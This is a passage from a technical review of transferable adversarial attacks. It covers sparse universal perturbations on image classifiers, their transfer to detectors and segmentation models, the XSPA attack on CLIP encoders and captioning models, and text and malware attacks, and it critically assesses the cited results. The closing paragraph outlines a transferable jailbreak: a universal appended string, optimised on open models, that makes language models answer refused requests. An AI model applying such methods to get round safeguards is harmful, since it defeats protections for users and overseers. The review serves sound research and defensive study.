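The p-norm limits the perturbation, and the q-norm measures the disturbance. Both papers use p = ∞, which caps the perturbation's amplitude. With q = 1, every hidden number counts in proportion to its change, while a large q makes the biggest changes dominate.

To get a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets add up the disturbance over a batch of images. Kuvshinova and colleagues also limit the number of non-zero entries to k:

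$$\max_v \sum_{x} \|J(x)v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = 1, \quad \|v\|_0 \le k$$

The attacker then multiplies v by the chosen amplitude. The method needs no labels. It has no decision boundary to stop at, so it uses the whole budget.

With 64 images and an amplitude of 10, the dense attack changed the predictions of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 52%, 60% and 44% of ImageNet validation images, respectively. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that this perturbation, which looked like a pattern of edges, transfers because every network learns to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts them all.

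### Truncated power iteration

The sparse problem is NP-hard, so Kuvshinova and colleagues adapted an approximate method from Yuan and Zhang (2011), in *Truncated Power Method for Sparse Eigenvalue Problems*. It starts from a random v and repeats these steps:

1. Multiply each image's Jacobian by v to get the disturbance that v causes.
2. Apply ψ_q(z) = sign(z)|z|^(q−1) to every entry of that disturbance, multiply by the transposed Jacobian, and add up the results over the images. This gives a vector d with one entry per colour value, which measures how much that value contributes to the disturbance.
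3. Keep the k entries of d with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Rescale the result so that its p-norm is 1. With p = ∞, this turns every remaining entry into +1 or −1.

The attack begins with a large k and lowers it gradually. Automatic differentiation computes the two products directly, so the attack never has to store the Jacobian, which Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate would take about 30 terabytes for an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images.

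A small matrix shows how the iteration works, with two hidden numbers, three colour values, p = q = 2 and k = 1:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If v has a single non-zero entry, Jv is one column of J, up to sign, so the best choice is the longest column. The columns have lengths 3, 4 and √5 ≈ 2.24, which gives v = (0, 1, 0).

Starting from (1, 1, 1), the first product is (4, 6), and multiplying by the transposed matrix gives (12, 24, 16). The second entry is the largest, so the iteration finds the right answer in one round. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the products are (3, 0) and (9, 0, 3). The first entry stays the largest, so the iteration is stuck on the first column, which has length 3.

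Yuan and Zhang's guarantee requires a starting vector that already overlaps with the answer. They suggest finding one by first running the method with a larger k. A more recent analysis, *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices* (2026), weighs the progress from each multiplication against the loss from cutting entries. That loss depends on how well k entries can approximate the unrestricted answer. These guarantees apply to p = q = 2, so they don't cover the attack, which uses p = ∞ and worked best with q = 1.

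### The ImageNet experiment

Kuvshinova and colleagues fitted each perturbation to 256 ImageNet validation images. They used another 5,000 to choose the layer, q and the shape of the changed areas (single pixels or small squares), and tested on the remaining 44,744. The search over settings took 765 hours of computing time on high-end GPUs, so the attack required much more than the 256 images used for fitting.

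The nine source models were seven convolutional networks and two transformers, DeiT and ViT. Early layers generally worked best. The search selected the first encoder layer in both transformers, a layer in the second dense block of DenseNet-161, and the second pooling layer of Inception-v3. In the ResNets, it selected the second or third of the four layer groups.

The next table shows the percentage of images on which each network's prediction changed. Results for a network's own perturbation are in italics and are excluded from the means.

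| Computed on | DenseNet-161 | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B3 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Wide ResNet-101 | DeiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | *89* | 15 | 9 | 55 | 84 | 69 | 93 | 17 | 17 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79 | *37* | 9 | 42 | 88 | 77 | 79 | 23 | 28 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 76 | 28 | *15* | 41 | 77 | 66 | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Inception-v3 | 94 | 36 | 15 | *85* | 98 | 96 | 97 | 31 | 58 |
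| ResNet-101 | 90 | 19 | 10 | 61 | *95* | 88 | 96 | 17 | 23 |
| ResNet-152 | 84 | 22 | 10 | 60 | 97 | *95* | 95 | 21 | 30 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 87 | 17 | 9 | 56 | 91 | 79 | *94* | 17 | 21 |
| DeiT | 75 | 41 | 11 | 51 | 76 | 71 | 80 | *43* | 31 |
| ViT | 77 | 22 | 10 | 64 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 33 | *53* |
| Mean, sparse | 83 | 25 | 10 | 54 | 89 | 81 | 88 | 23 | 30 |
| Mean, dense | 23 | 23 | 9 | 33 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 19 | 15 |

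The dense perturbations come from Khrulkov and Oseledets' method. The sparse ones transferred better in 61 of the 72 pairs and averaged 54%, compared with 22% for the dense ones. Two dense results look odd because the perturbations from DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on about 90% of images, while Inception-v3's own dense perturbation fooled it on only 28%. Without those two results, the dense mean for Inception-v3 would be 14%.

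At a density of 5%, the networks' own sparse perturbations fooled them on 67% of images on average, which supports the abstract's claim of more than 50%, though the rates for the two EfficientNets and DeiT were below 50%. The abstract also claims results comparable to the dense attack with less than 1% of the pixels. For four convolutional networks, densities of 0.27% to 0.56% matched the dense attack, which fooled the source model on 28% to 50% of images. The transfer table covers only the 5% density.

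These rates count every changed prediction, including those on images the network had already misclassified. Counting only correctly classified images lowers EfficientNet-B3's rate on its own perturbation from 15.2% to 9.7%. The networks take images of different sizes, so Kuvshinova and colleagues cropped perturbations or padded them with zeros to fit. A pattern made for 224 × 224 pixels changes only 2.8% of the pixels at Inception-v3's input size and leaves the border untouched. This probably lowered transfer to Inception-v3.

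### The sparse perturbations were much stronger

In the journal version of the paper, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025) write that their results highlight "the importance of sparsity constraint for attack transferability". But the sparse perturbations could change a colour value by up to 255, and the dense ones by only 10.

The sparse perturbations were also larger overall. Changing 5% of the pixels by 255 gives a root-mean-square size of 57, compared with 10 for the dense attack. Clipping to the valid range reduces the sparse perturbation's size, but it would still be about 16 if the attack changed only one colour value in each of those pixels, by half the range.

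At equal amplitude, a sparse perturbation can't beat the best dense one on the objective both attacks share, because the dense attack can also use any sparse perturbation. In the small matrix, changing the second value by 1 disturbs the hidden layer by 4, while changing all three by 1 disturbs it by √(16 + 36) ≈ 7.2. The sparse attack would need an amplitude of 1.8 to match that. Sparsity could still help transfer if it kept the attack from exploiting peculiarities of the source model, but testing that requires comparing the attacks at equal amplitude.

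Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability*, come closer to such a test. Their attack, DEceit, searches for a universal perturbation by querying the network and combining the best candidates. With a cap of 10 throughout, it changed the networks' predictions on these shares of images:

| Pixels changed | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | GoogLeNet |
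|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 65.66% | 59.55% | 61.56% |
| 10,000 (20%) | 68.95% | 63.25% | 66.89% |
| 50,176 (all) | 83.96% | 83.03% | 84.96% |

The attack fooled fewer images on every network it queried when it changed fewer pixels. Ghosh and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the fooling rate on a second network by the fooling rate on the queried network, and this ratio barely depended on the number of pixels. If the ratio stays the same while the rate on the queried network falls, the perturbation fools fewer images on the second network too. The first-order model predicts the same pattern.

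However, these rates are hard to believe. DEceit tried only about 2,500 candidates. The reported signal-to-noise ratio implies that its all-pixel perturbation has a root-mean-square size of about 5.6, almost the same as uniform random noise with a cap of 10. In Liu and colleagues' tests, random noise four times that size caused errors on at most a third of images. The experiment would need replication before it could count as strong evidence against the claim.

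The choice of dense attacks for comparison also favoured the sparse attack. On Inception-v3, Kuvshinova and colleagues' dense singular vector reached 28%, while their sparse one reached 85%. Ghosh and colleagues list two earlier dense generators, NAG and GAP, that reached 90% and 83% on the same network with an amplitude of 10. Those generators may have used far more training data, but newer methods need none. *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-Semantic Prior* (Lee et al., 2025) reports dense universal perturbations that transfer better between convolutional networks than earlier ones do, including some fitted to real images.

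The experiment shows that changing a few pixels drastically can work better than changing all of them faintly. The uncapped results from He and colleagues also support this. Kuvshinova and colleagues justify the higher amplitude on the grounds that people can still recognise the images. That is a reasonable limit for a practical attack, but it leaves open whether sparsity or amplitude improved the transfer.

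### Adversarial patterns or generic noise

At full amplitude, the attack adds or subtracts 255 at each chosen colour value, so after clipping the result is always 255 or 0, whatever the image contained. This closely resembles impulse noise, except that the attack chooses which values to change and whether to raise or lower them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) describes impulse noise as a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause.

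How much this choice matters is uncertain, because the transfer rate depended far more on the target than on the source. Each source's average rate across the other networks was between 45% and 66%, while each target's was between 10% and 89%. EfficientNet-B3's perturbation fooled EfficientNet-B3 on only 15% of images but fooled ResNet-101 on 77%. Kuvshinova and colleagues say the EfficientNet perturbations look like white noise. If so, noise-like patterns of saturated pixels are enough to fool a ResNet most of the time.

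ViT's perturbation supports the same conclusion. It fooled ResNet-101 on 98% of images, more than ResNet-101's own perturbation did, even though it seems tailored to ViT's design. It forms a grid along the borders of the patches into which ViT cuts an image, and ResNet-101 has no patches. On DeiT, which also works on patches, its rate was 33%, barely above the 31% for Inception-v3's perturbation.

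Kuvshinova and colleagues think EfficientNets resist the attack because their design limits the flow of gradients, which makes perturbations harder to compute. That can't explain why perturbations computed on other networks also failed on EfficientNet-B3. EfficientNet-B3 seems to tolerate such perturbations regardless of which network they were computed on.

Still, the pattern makes some difference. The perturbation made for DeiT fooled it on 43% of images, while those made for other networks fooled it on 17% to 33%. Inception-v3's perturbation fooled ViT on 58% of images and DenseNet-161's fooled it on only 17%, although both changed about 5% of the pixels with the same amplitude limit. The fooling rate of random noise with a given density and strength should not vary that much between draws.

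A 3 × 3 median filter should help to identify the cause, because it replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes most isolated pixels. Filtering reduced EfficientNet-B0's rate from 37% to 17% but raised DenseNet-161's from 89% to 95%. A filter can also change predictions on clean images, and Kuvshinova and colleagues don't report how often it did, which makes the DenseNet-161 result hard to interpret.

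They report no random-pixel control either, and TSAA's uncapped results also lack one. Ghosh and colleagues did include one for the network they queried. Ten pixels with optimised positions and values fooled that network more often than 200 random pixels did under the same cap of 128. But they didn't compare random and optimised pixels on a second network, which is the comparison that matters for transfer.

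### Why a few hundred images suffice

Drawing on many images raised the transfer of He and colleagues' generator by about 20 points. A universal perturbation also draws on many images, but it has much less to learn because it doesn't adapt to new ones. Khrulkov and Oseledets reached a 56% fooling rate on VGG-19 with 16 images, and adding more hardly helped. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that the sparse attack's fooling rate levelled off after 256 images.

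The choice of early layers probably explains part of this. A network's first convolution is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every image and can be computed from just one. In later layers, the Jacobian depends more on the image the deeper the layer. A generator has to learn how to respond to different images, so these results don't show that a few hundred would be enough to train one.

The results also don't show that using many images caused the high transfer rates. Kuvshinova and colleagues' attack differs from SparseFool or PGD0 in several other ways, including its hidden-layer objective and its amplitude of up to 255. Fitting the same attack to a single image, with the same density and amplitude, would isolate the effect of using many images.

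Other work shares parts of this approach. *Sparse-RS* had already found universal patches using only queries, but a patch covers one connected area. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) also builds perturbations from singular vectors of a Jacobian, but for one image at a time and without limiting how many pixels change. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses one perturbation for all frames of a video. It penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of the perturbation's singular values. This favours simple patterns such as stripes, but the perturbation can still change every pixel.

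## Transfer to other tasks and other kinds of data

Nearly all the targets so far were classifiers that give one label to a whole picture. Researchers have also tested whether adversarial images disrupt systems that locate objects, describe a picture or answer questions about it. In their review, Yuan and colleagues rank transfer between tasks as the hardest of three levels. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much of the source model the target contains.

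### What the two models share

Most vision systems have two parts. A feature network φ, also called a backbone or encoder, turns the image x into lists of numbers that describe its content. A head h then turns those numbers into the output, such as a label, a set of bounding boxes or a sentence. The full model computes h(φ(x)).

Papers use the phrase "cross-task transfer" for very different situations. If the target has its own head h_t but reuses the source's feature network, its output on the altered image is

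$$h_t\big(\varphi(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attacker can compute φ(x + δ) exactly, because φ is also part of the source model. Suppose φ has features for fur, edges and sky, and the attack changes their values for a dog photograph from (5, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 4). Every head connected to φ then receives (0, 3, 4), whatever its task. A head that marks the dog's pixels will probably fail, while one that uses only the edge feature will give the same output as before. This is the easiest kind of transfer, since the attacker has white-box access to most of the target.

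If the target has a separate feature network φ′ for the same kind of image, the perturbation must disturb φ′ as well. The attacker then faces the usual problem of transfer between classifiers and also does not know the target's head. In the example, φ′ might map the altered image to (4, 3, 1), and the target would still find the dog.

If the target takes text or a list of software features as input, the attacker can't add δ to that input at all.

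Many real systems fall between the first two situations. Developers often initialize a detector with the weights of a trained classifier and then train it further, which changes φ. The source and target may therefore have the same architecture and similar but not identical features.

### Dense attacks on features

Several dense attacks aim for transfer between tasks by disturbing features instead of labels. Gu and colleagues describe dispersion reduction, a 2020 method that lowers the standard deviation of an intermediate feature map:

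$$\min_\delta\; \mathrm{std}\big(\varphi_l(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here φ_l(x + δ) is the output of layer l. A map with the values (0, 0, 8, 0) has a strong response in one place and a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the attack turns it into (2, 2, 2, 2), the standard deviation is zero and the map no longer shows where anything is. Classifiers, detectors and segmentation models all need that information. The attack needs no labels from these tasks.

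The cross-domain generator of 2019, a dense attack used as a comparison for TSAA, was designed to fool networks trained on different kinds of pictures from the source model's. "Domain" here means the kind of picture, and the task can stay the same. The generator compares the source model's outputs on the clean and altered images.

In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a dense generator against two transformers that had learned without labels, one by matching different views of the same picture and the other by filling in hidden patches. The generator learns to make the features of the altered image point away from those of the clean one. With a cap of 10, it fooled six convolutional classifiers on 82% to 97% of images and five transformers on 41% to 85%. TSAA and GPG with density feedback,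 which had the same cap but changed only about a tenth of the pixels, fooled transformers on about 13% of images. They used a different source model and different targets, so density is only one possible reason for the gap.

Transfer improved when Wu and colleagues attacked deeper layers, but dropped at the last one. They attribute the drop to how closely the last layer fits its training task. If they are right, an attacker who wants to disturb several tasks should target a deep layer before the last. The paper reports an average gain of about 6% over earlier generators on classification datasets other than ImageNet. Its main experiments include no detectors or segmentation models.

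Transfer can be weak even when two models perform the same task. In *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested three networks that mark the most eye-catching object in a picture. They adapted a dense attack from semantic segmentation and scored each network by its best F-measure, which combines how much of the object it finds with how much of the marked area is correct, with 1 being a perfect score. Scores in italics are for networks attacked with their own perturbations.

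| Perturbation computed on | SRM | DGRL | PiCANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| SRM | *0.263* | 0.780 | 0.842 |
| DGRL | 0.778 | *0.248* | 0.844 |
| PiCANet | 0.772 | 0.799 | *0.253* |

The attack ruined the output of the source network but lowered another network's score by at most 0.051. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks' gradients may be orthogonal, but the small size of the perturbations is at least as likely an explanation. If the survey measured size the way the original segmentation attack did, the perturbations had a root-mean-square size below 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Dense perturbations that small also rarely transfer between classifiers.

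Perturbations transferred from the other two networks lowered SRM's score by 0.039 and 0.045, compared with 0.025 for random noise with a size of about 25, but PiCANet resisted both the noise and the perturbations.

### Sparse generators against detectors and segmentation models

Ming and colleagues tested EGS-TSSA and TSAA on eight models for other tasks. They used generators trained to fool an ImageNet classifier, without retraining them, and set no limit on how much a colour value could change. The training objective did not involve boxes or regions, so any effect on these models is a by-product of attacking a classifier.

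The three segmentation models labelled the pixels of photographs from the VOC2012 validation set. Their score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. The five detectors drew boxes on photographs from the COCO validation set. Their score is average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and draws fewer wrong boxes. It is averaged over ten thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one, from 50% to 95%.

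| Target | Score | Clean | TSAA from Inception-v3 | EGS-TSSA from Inception-v3 | TSAA from ResNet-50 | EGS-TSSA from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | mIoU | 64.01 | 27.34 | 24.52 | 45.73 | 34.04 |
| DeepLabV3 | mIoU | 69.11 | 46.10 | 43.99 | 58.77 | 49.18 |
| LR-ASPP | mIoU | 60.77 | 40.26 | 41.02 | 54.60 | 47.26 |
| Mask R-CNN | AP | 37.85 | 25.70 | 24.81 | 24.68 | 23.89 |
| Faster R-CNN | AP | 36.95 | 23.81 | 22.95 | 22.97 | 21.47 |
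| SSD300 | AP | 25.11 | 19.39 | 18.55 | 21.59 | 18.38 |
| RetinaNet | AP | 36.36 | 22.48 | 21.70 | 20.97 | 17.80 |
| FCOS | AP | 39.19 | 26.42 | 25.89 | 26.21 | 22.41 |

EGS-TSSA reduced performance more than TSAA in 15 of the 16 comparisons. With Inception-v3 as the source, it lowered the average mIoU from 64.63 to 36.51 and the average AP from 35.09 to 22.78. With ResNet-50, mIoU fell to 43.50 and AP to 20.79. Average recall, which measures how many of the objects a detector finds, fell from 49.90 to 37.16 with Inception-v3 and 34.51 with ResNet-50. These are drops in graded scores, so they can't be compared directly with a classifier's error rate.

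On ImageNet, the same generators changed 0.45% to 0.59% of the pixels. Ming and colleagues don't report this share for COCO or VOC2012. It varies from image to image, so it may have been higher or lower on these datasets, whose photographs often show several objects.

They also don't name the feature networks in the detectors, so these results could reflect partly shared features. The clean scores match those published for the ready-made detectors in the software library torchvision, where SSD300 uses VGG-16 and the other four use ResNet-50. If these were the models tested, replacing Inception-v3 with ResNet-50 as the source should help most against the four ResNet-50 detectors.

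Changing the source model from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 increased the share of AP that EGS-TSSA removed from RetinaNet from 40% to 51%, and from FCOS from 34% to 43%. The share rose by 2 to 4 percentage points for the two R-CNN detectors and hardly changed for SSD300, from 26% to 27%. With TSAA, the same change reduced the damage to SSD300 from 23% to 14% but slightly increased it for the other four detectors.

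The segmentation results fit this explanation less well, because Inception-v3 was the more damaging source for all three models. Shared features may contribute to the damage, then, but they can't account for most of it. Testing the attacks against two versions of one detector that differ only in the feature network would measure how much shared features contribute.

The detection tests, like the uncapped classification tests, have no control with random pixels. A few hundred extreme pixels might confuse a detector wherever they lie. The noise tests by Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this explains the whole drop in AP. Gaussian noise with a root-mean-square size of about 25 lowered the scores of three deep salient-object networks by an average of only 5%. EGS-TSSA's perturbations can't have exceeded a size of about 20 at its ImageNet densities, yet they reduced the detectors'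 AP by more than a third. But isolated extreme pixels differ from Gaussian noise, and the tasks differ too, so a direct control is still necessary.

### An X-shaped attack on image and text encoders

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with text. Many of them build on CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar encodings. To classify an image without further training, called zero-shot classification, the user encodes a short text for each class and picks the one most similar to the image:

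$$z_k = \frac{\langle v, e_k\rangle}{\tau}$$

Here v is the image encoding, e_k the encoding of the text for class k, and τ a constant. Both encodings have length 1, so the product ⟨v, e_k⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them.

Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, attack such an encoder by changing only pixels on two thin lines that cross to form an X. The mask depends on a chosen centre, angles, length and width, and has the same shape for every image. The source model therefore determines the colour changes but not their positions. The loss adds up several terms, two of which compare the image with text:

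$$\mathcal{L}_{tar} = -\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{u} \langle v, f_t(p_u)\rangle \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{src} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{w} \langle v, f_t(q_w)\rangle$$

The p_u are wrong descriptions or answers, the q_w are correct ones, and f_t is the text encoder. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "a dog on grass" and 0.18 to "a bus on a street". With one text of each kind and equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.12. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.27, the sum falls to −0.05 and the image encoding is now closer to the bus description than to the dog description.

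Another term pushes the classification away from the correct class or towards a chosen one. The last term penalises large changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels on each line. XSPA updates the pixels with momentum and input diversity. Early iterations give more weight to the classification term, and later ones give more to the texts.

Hu and colleagues report in the main text that the mask covers 1.76% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 883 pixels. In further tests on 384 × 384 images, described in the appendix, the mask covers 1,532 of 147,456 pixels, or 1.04%. The attack in those tests could change a colour value by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255, more than six times the cap of 10 in most sparse transfer tests. The reported signal-to-noise ratio implies a root-mean-square change of about 5.

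### Which encoder was the source?

The main test used 300 COCO photographs and four encoders, all of them vision transformers, which had to choose among 80 classes.

| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under XSPA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.00% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.67% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 60.33% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.67% |

These transfer rates look high for such a sparse attack, but the largest drop in the table may be on the source model itself. The main text describes the source only as "CLIP-style", while the appendix names OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 as the source in its own tests. If the main test also used that model, only the other three rows show transfer.

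Even those three rows may not show transfer. Hu and colleagues describe the optimisation converging on all four encoders, which would make more sense if they had computed the perturbations separately on each. They also had GPT-4o rate how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. The clean images received 3.65 for every encoder, but XSPA's images received between 2.71 and 2.89 depending on the encoder. A single set of adversarial images should have received nearly the same rating each time. But this evidence is indirect, and the paper's overview describes a single source model, so the rows could show either transfer or success on the model each perturbation was computed on.

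The success rates in the paper are also slightly inflated. The paper reports a 59.33% success rate for XSPA on OpenAI's encoder, which is 100% minus the encoder's accuracy under attack, but the encoder had already misclassified 7% of the clean images. The drop in accuracy equals about 56% of the images it had classified correctly.

### Captions and answers

Hu and colleagues also tested six models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. GPT-4 graded the captions for consistency with the picture and the answers for correctness.

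| Model | Captions, clean | Captions under XSPA | Answers, clean | Answers under XSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 46.40 | 68.00 | 47.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 44.20 | 64.00 | 48.87 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 11.60 | 45.00 | 14.29 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L encoder) | 75.10 | 21.90 | 63.00 | 18.62 |
| BLIP-2 | 74.96 | 59.00 | 54.00 | 19.72 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.50 | 40.90 | 68.00 | 43.67 |

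The image encoder alone can't explain the differences between models. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both use EVA-CLIP's encoder, but InstructBLIP lost more than twice as large a share of its caption score as BLIP-2 did, and a smaller share of its score for answers. The language part of the model, the judge or the wording of the request must also matter.

The size of the drops is uncertain. The clean answer scores and those for three comparison attacks based on lighting and shadows are all whole numbers, but XSPA's are not. The clean scores may therefore come from an earlier evaluation with other questions or images. The judge model adds further uncertainty. On 60 captions, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, and GPT-4 gave scores about a tenth of the scale higher. They agreed on 93% of 60 answers. No human ratings are available, and Hu and colleagues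 treat the caption scores as secondary evidence.

The appendix reports a stricter test with a known source encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. For each image, the researchers chose in advance a wrong object that the attack should make the models identify. They used BLIP-2 for captions and LLaVA-1.6 for answers, neither of which uses that encoder. They kept the 214 images for which the clean caption didn't mention the chosen object and at least one chosen answer was absent.

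| Result | XSPA | Pixels chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Source encoder picks the chosen class | 177 of 214 | 203 of 214 |
| Caption mentions the chosen object | 0 of 214 | 0 of 214 |
| At least one chosen answer appears | 9 of 214 | 8 of 214 |
| All chosen answers appear | 3 of 214 | 3 of 214 |

The attack steered its source model on 83% of the images but never made a caption mention the chosen object. A few answers did change, but this may not be due to steering, because a perturbation can change an answer by chance and Hu and colleagues report no control with random perturbations.

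This outcome and the large drops in the main test can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Lowering caption quality is an untargeted goal, and untargeted attacks also transfer between classifiers more easily than targeted ones. The source may also differ. If Hu and colleagues computed the main test's perturbations on each model's own encoder, those models shared features with the source, unlike the models in the appendix.

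Another possible cause is the attack's objective. XSPA changes a single encoding that summarises the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives separate features for image patches, and BLIP-2 also draws on patch features. The summary could resemble a bus while most patches still clearly show a dog.

According to Gu and colleagues, a dense attack from 2024 targets the patches directly, moving each patch's encoding away from its clean version, and the resulting images fool models on several vision-language tasks. Combining that attack's loss with a sparse mask would show whether XSPA fails to steer captions because of its own loss or because it changes so few pixels.

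### Does the X shape help?

The second attack in the table chooses the 1,532 pixels with the largest loss gradients on the clean image and otherwise works like XSPA. Over three runs with different random seeds on all 300 images, it made the source model pick the chosen class 94.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the X. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7.8 to 14.4 points. Fixing the shape as an X therefore lowers the success rate on the source model, and Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of constrained shapes, not as the best choice of pixels.

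A fixed support might transfer better because it isn't fitted to the peculiarities of the source. The gradient-chosen pixels led by 26 images on the source encoder but trailed by one on answers, so their advantage did not carry over. The two attacks had only 17 successes on answers between them, which is weak evidence about which support transfers better. Comparing their untargeted success on the six captioning models would give many more successes to count.

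The paper's other ablations probably measure source success as well, since all but one used only OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Success rose from 23% to 70% as the allowed amplitude increased, and it levelled off at around 200 iterations on all four encoders. Removing the penalty on large changes lowered success from 70.0% to 59.3%, and removing the penalty on uneven lines lowered it to 55.7%. These drops are surprising because a penalty normally makes an attack weaker. Hu and colleagues think the penalties stabilise the optimisation, but they report no separate runs for this comparison.

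The appendix doesn't support the title's claim that the attack is imperceptible. XSPA's images were closer to the originals than images with gradient-chosen pixels on two measures of visual similarity, but further away on two others. A thin X that changes pixel values by up to 64 may be easy to see against a plain sky. A study with human viewers is still incomplete.

All six captioning models date from 2023 or early 2024. Gu and colleagues report that dense adversarial images computed on CLIP or a similar encoder have fooled MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and Google's Bard, but that transfer between large multimodal models was very limited at the time. Niu and colleagues' dense attack worked on more recent commercial models, but it could change every pixel by up to 16, so it doesn't show how those models would respond to changes in 1% of the pixels.

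### Words and binary features

In some kinds of data, such as text, almost every attack is sparse. Replacing two words in a 40-word review changes 5% of it. An attack can't change every word slightly, because a word can't move a tenth of the way towards a synonym. Instead of an amplitude cap, the requirement that the review keep its meaning limits which replacements the attack may use.

An invented example shows how such an attack can overfit. Two classifiers rate film reviews by adding up a weight for each word, and a positive total means a good review.

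| Word | Weight in the source | Weight in the target |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| absorbing | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Replacing "gripping" with "absorbing" lowers the source model's total by 1.7 but the target model's by only 0.1. "Absorbing" may have been too rare in the source model's training data for it to learn that the word is praise. Replacing "gripping" with "decent" lowers the totals by 1.5 and 1.2, so an attacker who averaged the effects over several source models would be more likely to choose "decent". But "decent" is weaker praise, so it also changes the meaning more.

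A survey by Gu and colleagues describes 2020 work by Yuan's team on how architecture and other factors affect transfer between text classifiers. The team used a genetic algorithm to find an ensemble of source models whose adversarial examples transferred well. The survey gives no transfer rates for text, so they can't be compared with the rates for sparse image attacks.

Malware detectors often describe a program by a list of yes-or-no features. Each entry of the perturbation is then −1, 0 or 1, and three of the usual measures of size contain the same information:

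$$\|\delta\|_0 = \|\delta\|_1 = \|\delta\|_2^2$$

If an attack flips ten binary features, the L0 and L1 norms of the perturbation are both 10 and the L2 norm is √10. Each flip changes a feature by exactly 1, so an attacker can't trade the number of changes against their size, as an attacker on images can. Transfer results are therefore easier to interpret, because a sparser perturbation is always smaller in L1 and L2 norm as well.

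Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer on this kind of data in their DREBIN experiment, at a density of no more than 1%. About half of the feature groups that fooled the source network also fooled a second one. That rate is far higher than for most capped image attacks, but each flip completely changed a feature that mattered for classification.

Demontis and colleagues based their finding that simpler models usually make better sources partly on tests with Android malware. A simple source might matter even more for sparse attacks, since a complex model can depend heavily on a few features that another model ignores. An attack on the complex model would use its few allowed changes on exactly those features.

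Such attacks must also keep the program working, whereas a pixel in an image can take any colour. Changing some features would break the program, so a perturbed feature list that fools a detector may not correspond to any working program. Transfer rates measured on feature lists can therefore overstate the practical threat.

### Why only the method can carry over

A pixel mask lists positions in an image, and each position refers to the same small area of the scene for every model that takes the image as input. In other kinds of data, feature 57 of an app might stand for a permission that the app requests, and the 57th word of a review has no fixed meaning. An attacker therefore can't apply a mask computed on ImageNet to a text or a program. The perturbation δ can't be transferred either, because it is a grid of colour changes and a model for text or programs has no colour values to add it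 to.

Video is an intermediate case because its frames are images. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes how researchers fooled video classifiers by computing dense perturbations on image models and applying them to video frames. The survey attributes this transfer to similar low-level features. An attacker could apply a sparse mask to each frame in the same way.

Three-dimensional point clouds, such as those from laser scanners, are less like images because they are sets of points in space with no grid of colours. According to Gu and colleagues, early attacks on point clouds transferred poorly between networks. Researchers improved transfer by requiring the altered cloud to remain adversarial after reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. This resembles input diversity for images, since both methods are designed to find perturbations that still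 work after the input changes.

Attacks can rank positions by their effect on the loss, and average over several source models, whenever the loss can be differentiated with respect to the input. Techniques that depend on the image grid, such as random resizing, don't carry over to data without one. Sign steps under an amplitude cap only work on values that can change gradually, so text attacks have to search over whole words instead.

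The best-known transferable attack on language models follows this pattern. Gu and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that appends one fixed string to many different requests to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. Its designers optimised the string on several openly available models, and it also worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT. The string is the same for every input, like a universal perturbation, and its position is chosen in advance, like that of XSPA's cross.
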